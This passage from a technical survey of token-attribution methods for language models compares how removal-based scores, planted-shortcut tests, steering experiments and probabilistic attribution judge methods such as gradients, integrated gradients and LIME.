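Feng and colleagues had trained their models to do nearly the opposite. They rewarded uncertainty on the reduced texts, which raised the average number of words left after reduction to 5.0 for SQuAD, 2.2 for SNLI and 2.9 for VQA, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. The two remedies are partly compatible, because a classifier trained on random fragments should also be unsure about those that fit several labels equally well. But both change the model, so neither can be used to explain one already deployed.

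### Scoring an explanation by removing words

Removal is also the standard way to test explanations, including many of the gradient methods in earlier sections. The two usual scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, have already appeared in the tests of integrated gradients. To write them out, let $E$ be the words that an explanation ranks highest and $p$ the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text:

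$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } E)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(\text{only } E)$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Confusingly, a low sufficiency score means that the chosen words are enough to sustain the prediction. Hase and colleagues average both scores over explanations that select 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words.

Sufficiency gives good scores to the kind of uninformative input that input reduction found. For the question about Tesla, keeping only "did" gives a score of $0.78 - 0.91 = -0.13$, which ranks "did" above the whole question as an explanation.

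The scores also favour explanations that use the same kind of removal as the test. If the test deletes one word, no method can beat occlusion by deletion, which has already tried deleting every word and ranked first the one whose loss lowers the output most. If the test used sampled replacements instead, Harbecke and Alt's method would be unbeatable for the same reason. On the review, a deletion test would give the best score to an explanation that ranks "good" first, while a test with BERT's replacements would probably give it to one that ranks "film" first. The bias remains when the test removes larger sets of words, but the matching method is no longer certain to score best, because words interact.

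Hase and colleagues tested a random search that tries random sets of words, applies the test to each set and keeps the best. Limited to about 1,000 runs, it beat LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered texts, in nine of ten comparisons on sufficiency. It also beat integrated gradients throughout. A more careful search did better still. These searches do well because they optimise the score directly, without any theory of how the model works.

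Training on fragments changes the scores a lot. The table gives the random search's scores in percentage points, first for ordinary BERT classifiers and then for those trained on fragments.

| Dataset | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.5 / 15.4 | 87.4 / 84.6 |
| BoolQ | −0.6 / −2.5 | 55.8 / 31.6 |
| Evidence Inference | −17.1 / −12.7 | 42.8 / 26.5 |
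| FEVER | −1.5 / −1.2 | 32.5 / 18.8 |
| MultiRC | −7.4 / −6.0 | 35.3 / 22.2 |

When classifiers are trained on fragments, comprehensiveness falls on every dataset, by as much as 24 points. Hase and colleagues attribute the fall to ordinary classifiers being unfamiliar with fragments, which makes it easier to find one that pushes them to an extreme output. Some high scores in the literature may therefore measure how easily unfamiliar input distorts a model's output. The classifiers trained on fragments may also have learned to rely on more words, in which case part of the fall reflects a real change in how they classify text.

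A gradient method that scores poorly on these tests gives different results from one kind of word removal. That counts against the method if we want to know what happens when words disappear, but it doesn't show that the method describes the network wrongly. Harbecke doubts that explanations and tests can be cleanly separated, because most objective tests can be turned into explanation methods that pass them perfectly.

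### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the developer Guide Labs, sorts these failures with two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first is agreement: the scores must predict what happens when someone makes a specified change, such as removing a word. If $\Delta\ell$ is the measured change in the output's logit and $\hat\Delta\ell$ is the change that the scores predict, agreement requires

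$$|\Delta\ell - \hat\Delta\ell| \le \xi$$

for some chosen tolerance $\xi$. The other condition is validity, which requires the change to be of a kind that the model's training covered.

According to the paper, gradients fail the agreement test because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes, while people care about the effect of removing a word. The swap from "great" to "awful" showed how large this gap can be. Removing a single word passes the test because the word's score is the measured change. Removal fails the validity test when the word is replaced with a zero vector, a random token or a mask that the model never learned to handle.

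The division is useful but slightly oversimplified. Integrated gradients also fails on validity, because it evaluates the model at points that its training did not cover. Removal can fail on agreement when several words are removed at once. For example, the scores of "New" and "York" add up to 2, but removing both words lowers the output by only 1.

Guide Labs proposes to satisfy validity by training the model with a filler from the start. Its diffusion language model, Steerling-8B, learns from texts in which masks replace a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all. A text with one masked word is ordinary input for this model, so its response reflects training. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. According to the paper, such constraints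 could also be added later through fine-tuning, but the guarantees would probably be weaker.

Even a perfectly trained mask leaves the problem of predictable words. If a model has learned the right probabilities for masked text, then for any output $y$

$$p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\; p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}, w)$$

by the ordinary rules of probability. The right-hand side is the average that Harbecke and Alt calculate by sampling, with the model's own probabilities in place of BERT's. An ideal classifier trained on randomly masked texts would satisfy the same equation. "York" would therefore still score close to zero after "New", because the model can guess what the mask hides. To find out whether the model uses the word itself, we would have to replace it with a different one, such as "Orleans", and accept an answer that holds only for that comparison.

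## Tests in which the right explanation is known

Researchers can avoid the bias of word-removal tests by arranging in advance which words a model relies on. Sushil and colleagues came close to this with their artificial medical documents. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* sets out a stricter test, in which researchers plant a word that reveals the label, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether each explanation method ranks it first.

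An example from the same paper shows why such a test is useful. The researchers used four methods to explain a BERT classifier's rating of one film review. "Eastwood" scored highest of all the tokens by the gradient's L2 norm, in the middle by integrated gradients, and lowest by gradient times input and by LIME. A developer who suspected that the classifier judged films by the names in them could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

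### Planting a word

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but not in general, such as rating a film by its lead actor. The researchers built theirs from tokens that occur nowhere in the original texts, including #0 and #1, and tried three kinds:

- Single token: a text with #0 has label 0, and a text with #1 has label 1.
- Token in context: the same rule holds, but only in texts that also contain another special token.
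- Ordered pair: the text contains both #0 and #1, and whichever comes first gives the label.

They used short film reviews (SST-2), film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. They copied random texts from each dataset, inserted shortcut tokens, labelled the copies by the rule and added them to the training data, making it 20 per cent larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted just one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that neither token alone determined the label.

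They then trained BERT classifiers and LSTMs on the mixtures. Each of these classifiers scored at least 99.7 per cent on test texts that all contained a shortcut. Classifiers trained without shortcuts scored 50 per cent on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Some texts happened to match their new label, which might make the shortcut less important there. The researchers therefore repeated the test with shortcuts that always reversed the original label, and the results were very similar.

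Their main measure is precision, the share of planted tokens that a method ranks at the top, meaning first place for a single-token shortcut and the top two places for a two-token shortcut. In a 20-token review, a random ranking would put a single planted token first about one time in 20. The table gives precision for the single token, token in context and ordered pair shortcuts, in that order, averaged over the three datasets. The integrated gradients rows show results for explaining the logit, and LIME used 3,000 altered texts with the unknown token as filler.

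| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 / 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.77 / 0.51 / 0.53 |
| Gradient, mean of entries | 0.41 / 0.42 / 0.42 | 0.37 / 0.33 / 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 / 0.45 / 0.43 | 1.00 / 0.60 / 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.43 / 0.45 / 0.43 | 1.00 / 0.78 / 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients, mask (BERT) or unknown token (LSTM) | 0.80 / 0.57 / 0.60 | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.76 |
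| Integrated gradients, padding | 0.48 / 0.40 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.77 |
| LIME | 0.99 / 0.75 / 0.75 | 1.00 / 0.78 / 0.77 |

The best method for BERT is one of the worst for the LSTM. The researchers suspect that BERT's residual connections, which let each layer add to a running total, make its gradients less noisy.

Success on an easy shortcut is also weak evidence of success on a harder one. For LSTMs trained on the long reviews, gradient times input found the single-token shortcut every time, but its precision on the token-in-context shortcut was 0.35. A precision near 0.5 on a two-token shortcut often means that the method finds one token and misses the other. In the toxic comments, a reader who ranked tokens by the LSTM's gradient norms had to check the top 26, on average, to find both tokens of the context shortcut, while with BERT the top two were enough.

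### Same derivatives, different scores

The first three rows of the table use the same derivatives, taken at the same points. In BERT, the L2 norm finds nearly every planted token, while the mean and the dot product find fewer than half. As in the tests by Sushil and colleagues, the difference comes from how each method reduces a token's derivatives to one score, so the discreteness of text cannot explain it.

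BERT's design suggests a cause for the mean's results. Before its first layer, BERT normalises each input vector, partly by subtracting the average of its entries. Raising all 768 numbers of an embedding by the same amount therefore does not change the output, and the derivatives at that embedding should sum to exactly zero. If so, the mean ranks tokens by rounding error. The gradients of the logit and the probability differ only by a positive factor, so they should rank tokens identically. They do for the L2 norm, and for the mean in the LSTM, but for the mean in BERT the precision on one shortcut changes from 0.38 to 0.34, which supports the rounding-error explanation.

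Normalisation also removes most of the effect of a vector's length, so shrinking the embeddings may hardly change what the first layer receives. That may be why integrated gradients with a zero baseline matched gradient times input to two decimal places on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut in BERT. Using 1,000 points on the path instead of 100 did not help. An image network that normalised its input in the same way could have both problems.

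Saturation also accounts for some of the failures. With a mask baseline, integrated gradients had an average precision of 0.65 in BERT when it explained the logit and 0.46 when it explained the probability. The path was the same in both cases, so the drop comes from the function that converts the logit into a probability.

Changing the baseline strongly affected the results in BERT. However, it changes which non-token points the path visits, where the path starts, and which difference the method explains, so the experiment cannot separate these effects. LIME offers a more direct comparison, since it evaluates the model only on sequences of tokens. It found fewer of the two-token shortcuts in BERT than the gradient norm did. Avoiding non-token points was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result.

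LIME was also affected by unfamiliar input. On short reviews with a token in context, its precision on BERT was 0.88 when it replaced tokens with the unknown token and 0.62 when it used the mask token. The researchers point out that training for the task had included the unknown token but not the mask token. The gap was much smaller for most other combinations.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of discreteness. To do that, researchers would have to keep a classifier's outputs on text fixed, change only its behaviour at points in embedding space that don't correspond to tokens, and measure the precision again. Wang and colleagues did something similar in 2020, changing the gradients of text classifiers while leaving their predictions nearly intact. But they altered the classifiers deliberately to make the gradients misleading, so their result shows how wrong gradients can be without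 measuring how wrong they usually are.

### How hard is the target?

A planted token is about as easy to find as a token can be, because it determines the label almost every time. Most words in a review shift the score a little, and their effect depends on their neighbours. High precision also requires only that the right tokens rank highest, however the credit is divided among them. The gradient gives uneven credit to "New" and "York" in model B, but this would not lower its precision, because both words would still take the top two places.

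The planted tokens were also new to the vocabulary, so their embeddings may differ from those of ordinary words in ways that raise the gradient. Precision alone cannot show whether a token ranks first because the model relies on it or because it is unusual.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, instead used real names as shortcuts. They cut film reviews down to two sentences around an actor's name, then inserted a "good" actor's name into some positive reviews and a "bad" actor's name into some negative ones. They trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. With a shortcut in 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, about 72 texts, the "bad" actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84 to 54 per cent, and the "good" actor's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70 to 33 per cent. With a shortcut in 1 per cent, the model misclassified every review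 with a misleading name.

This gives the names a known but not absolute effect and allows a fairer control. For 1,000 positive reviews, Eshuijs and colleagues compared each method's score for the bad actor with its score for a random name in the same place. A useful method should separate the two sets of scores.

Integrated gradients separated the names less well than LIME at every shortcut frequency tested. It also did less well than the paper's own method, head-based token attribution (HTA). HTA finds the attention heads whose output pushes the model towards one label and traces that effect back to the tokens the heads attended to. LIME and HTA were about equal at telling which of two names was the shortcut, but HTA left a wider gap between the scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. HTA also needs only one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

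Eshuijs and colleagues checked separately that the heads carry the shortcut. With those heads switched off, misleading names reduced accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30. However, they developed and tested HTA on the same kind of shortcut. They also did not test plain gradients, so the L2 norm that worked so well in BERT remains untested on their names.

### Judging an explanation by its use

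Most experiments on larger models have no known right explanation to compare against, so they judge explanations indirectly. *GrAInS*, for example, uses attributions to steer a model, which means changing its internal activations while it runs to improve its answers. It measures success by how much the answers improve.

The researchers explained the difference between the log-probabilities of a preferred answer and a worse one. They took the three tokens that most favoured the preferred answer and the three that most favoured the worse one, replaced each group with a baseline, and recorded how the activations changed. They used 50 examples per dataset to extract one direction of change for each layer, then added it to the activations during later runs.

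The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent, when different methods chose the tokens. The three datasets test truthfulness, recognition of toxic statements, and faithfulness to a supplied text.

| Choice of tokens | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2 | 48.1 | 68.0 | 50.1 |
| Random | 38.5 | 52.7 | 67.3 | 52.8 |
| Plain gradient | 41.7 | 55.3 | 69.1 | 55.4 |
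| SmoothGrad | 45.1 | 58.3 | 71.1 | 58.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.4 | 60.9 | 70.9 | 59.8 |

All three gradient methods beat a random choice, so their rankings contain usable information about a modern language model. Integrated gradients did best on average, though SmoothGrad was slightly ahead on FaithEval. The margins are small. The researchers tested about 690 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, so integrated gradients' lead of 2.3 points over SmoothGrad amounts to about 16 questions.

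In a separate check on TruthfulQA, researchers removed the selected tokens and measured the model's preference again. Removing tokens with large negative attributions raised the preference for the better answer, and removing those with large positive attributions lowered it. The sign of the integrated gradients attribution therefore predicted the direction of the change, at least for the highest-scoring tokens. These experiments used only 5 points per path, far fewer than an accurate total usually needs, so the top-ranked tokens may be right even when the sizes of their attributions are not.

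*GrAInS* cites saturation and implementation invariance as reasons to prefer integrated gradients to plain gradients, but plain gradients satisfy implementation invariance too.

The result seems to contradict the planted-shortcut tests, where the L2 norm of the plain gradient did far better than integrated gradients in BERT, but the two comparisons may not involve the same scores. Steering depends on knowing which tokens favour the worse answer, and a norm cannot show this. *Jacobian Scopes* disagrees more directly and concludes that integrated gradients performs poorly for large language models. But it reduced the attributions to a norm, which may partly explain that difference too.

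### Keeping the same amount of text

Some evaluations set token embeddings to zero at random instead of removing the highest-scoring words. They scale each token's score to between 0 and 1 and use it as the probability of keeping that token's embedding. To measure sufficiency, they compare the model's output on the altered input with its original output. To measure comprehensiveness, they reverse the probabilities, so that high-scoring tokens are the most likely to be zeroed.

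In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in this procedure. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text and so looks more sufficient. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, integrated gradients kept an average of 18 words, while random scores kept 80. The random scores got a sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients.

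Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random samples at each, and report the area under the resulting curve.

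They also propose a method called Grad-ELLM. In an attention layer, the output at the last position is a weighted sum of vectors from earlier tokens. Grad-ELLM multiplies each token's share of that sum by the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the sum, discards negative results, and adds the scores over several layers. This is close to gradient times input, but it uses the internal activations that a real text produced. Grad-ELLM also replaces the true attention weights with a less concentrated version, so more tokens get a substantial score.

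Huang and Chan tested the methods on five datasets, with 2,000 reviews from each of the two film-review collections. The table gives the averages for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B. Higher scores are better for both measures here, unlike for sufficiency as defined earlier.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.420 | 0.593 |
| Raw attention | 0.416 | 0.619 |
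| Plain gradient | 0.385 | 0.603 |
| Setting one token at a time to zero | 0.378 | 0.593 |
| Random scores | 0.377 | 0.510 |
| Gradient times input | 0.372 | 0.595 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.370 | 0.590 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.366 | 0.601 |

Integrated gradients did worse than random scores on comprehensiveness but clearly better on sufficiency. In each of the two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, random scores matched or beat three of the eight methods on comprehensiveness. Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan do not know whether this is because the tasks need a lot of context or because the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order.

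Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness in all three models, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. Huang and Chan chose the number of layers for each dataset and model by comparing results on the same measures. In one of the smaller models, Grad-ELLM also leads only because it scored 2.40 on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, and it falls to fourth place without that dataset. A score above 1 means that the damaged text changed the output more than setting every embedding to zero did.

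The tests replace embeddings with zero vectors, so the measure relies on points that do not correspond to any token. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the damaged inputs may differ from natural text. Their correction equalizes the amount of damage, but a method can still score well by finding the tokens whose removal disturbs the network most, for whatever reason.

They also ran a ranking test that removes 5 per cent of the tokens at a time and records how often the prediction changes. For Llama 3.1 8B, whether gradients beat random scores depended on the task. Plain and integrated gradients did slightly worse than random scores on the long film reviews (both 0.17, compared with 0.18) and clearly better on the yes-or-no questions (0.30 and 0.29, compared with 0.23).

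Such disagreements are consistent with the agreement condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which ties faithfulness to a specified kind of change. Steering, random damage and planted tokens test different things, so a ranking of methods on one test may not hold on the others.

### Averaging over every possible token

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid non-token points altogether. If $r$ is the model's response to a prompt $p$, the score of the token at position $i$ is

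$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_w P(w \mid p_{\setminus i})\; P(r \mid p_{\setminus i}, w)}$$

The denominator is the average that Harbecke and Alt estimate for classifiers, applied here to a whole response. Instead of asking BERT for likely replacements, Shilpika and colleagues use the model they are explaining. A model that writes from left to right does not directly give the probability of a word from the text on both sides, but Bayes' rule supplies it:

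$$P(w \mid \text{before}, \text{after}) \propto P(w \mid \text{before})\; P(\text{after} \mid \text{before}, w)$$

Suppose only two words could fill a position, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the response has a probability of 0.8 after the first word and 0.2 after the second. The weighted average is 0.65. If the prompt contains the first word, that word's score is $\log(0.8/0.65)$, or about 0.21. If it contains the second, the score is about −1.18, which means the response would be more likely with the other word.

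Like Harbecke and Alt's method, this one assigns low scores to predictable words. If the original token has probability $q$ given the rest of the prompt, the denominator is at least $q\,P(r \mid p)$, so the score cannot exceed $-\log q$. In practice, scores near zero mostly belonged to tokens the model could predict from the context.

Shilpika and colleagues applied the method to eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters, using seven prompts. On six of the models, they compared it with gradient times input, a gradient version of SHAP, LIME, occlusion and ReAGent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. They measured comprehensiveness, sufficiency, the effect of replacing high-scoring tokens, and how well the scores predicted the effect of random changes. They report that their method did better than the others or close to as well in most cases.

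Seven prompts are too few to rank six methods, and the replacement test resembles the method itself. The comparison also leaves out integrated gradients and the L2 norm, so it cannot settle the disagreement about them.

The exact calculation takes a lot of compute because the model must find the probability of the whole response again for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Shilpika and colleagues suggest limiting the sum to the most probable tokens, which should take far less.

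Because the scores refer to real tokens, people can test them by editing the prompt. In one test, Llama 3.2 1B was asked when the Cassini space probe was launched, and it gave a garbled answer that contained the right year, 1997. The prompt began with the word "Passage", which the model processes as two tokens. The second token, "age", had a negative score, and "entence" scored better in its place. Changing "Passage" to "Sentence" made the answer coherent. Changing only the second token, which produced the non-word "Passentence", worked just as well.
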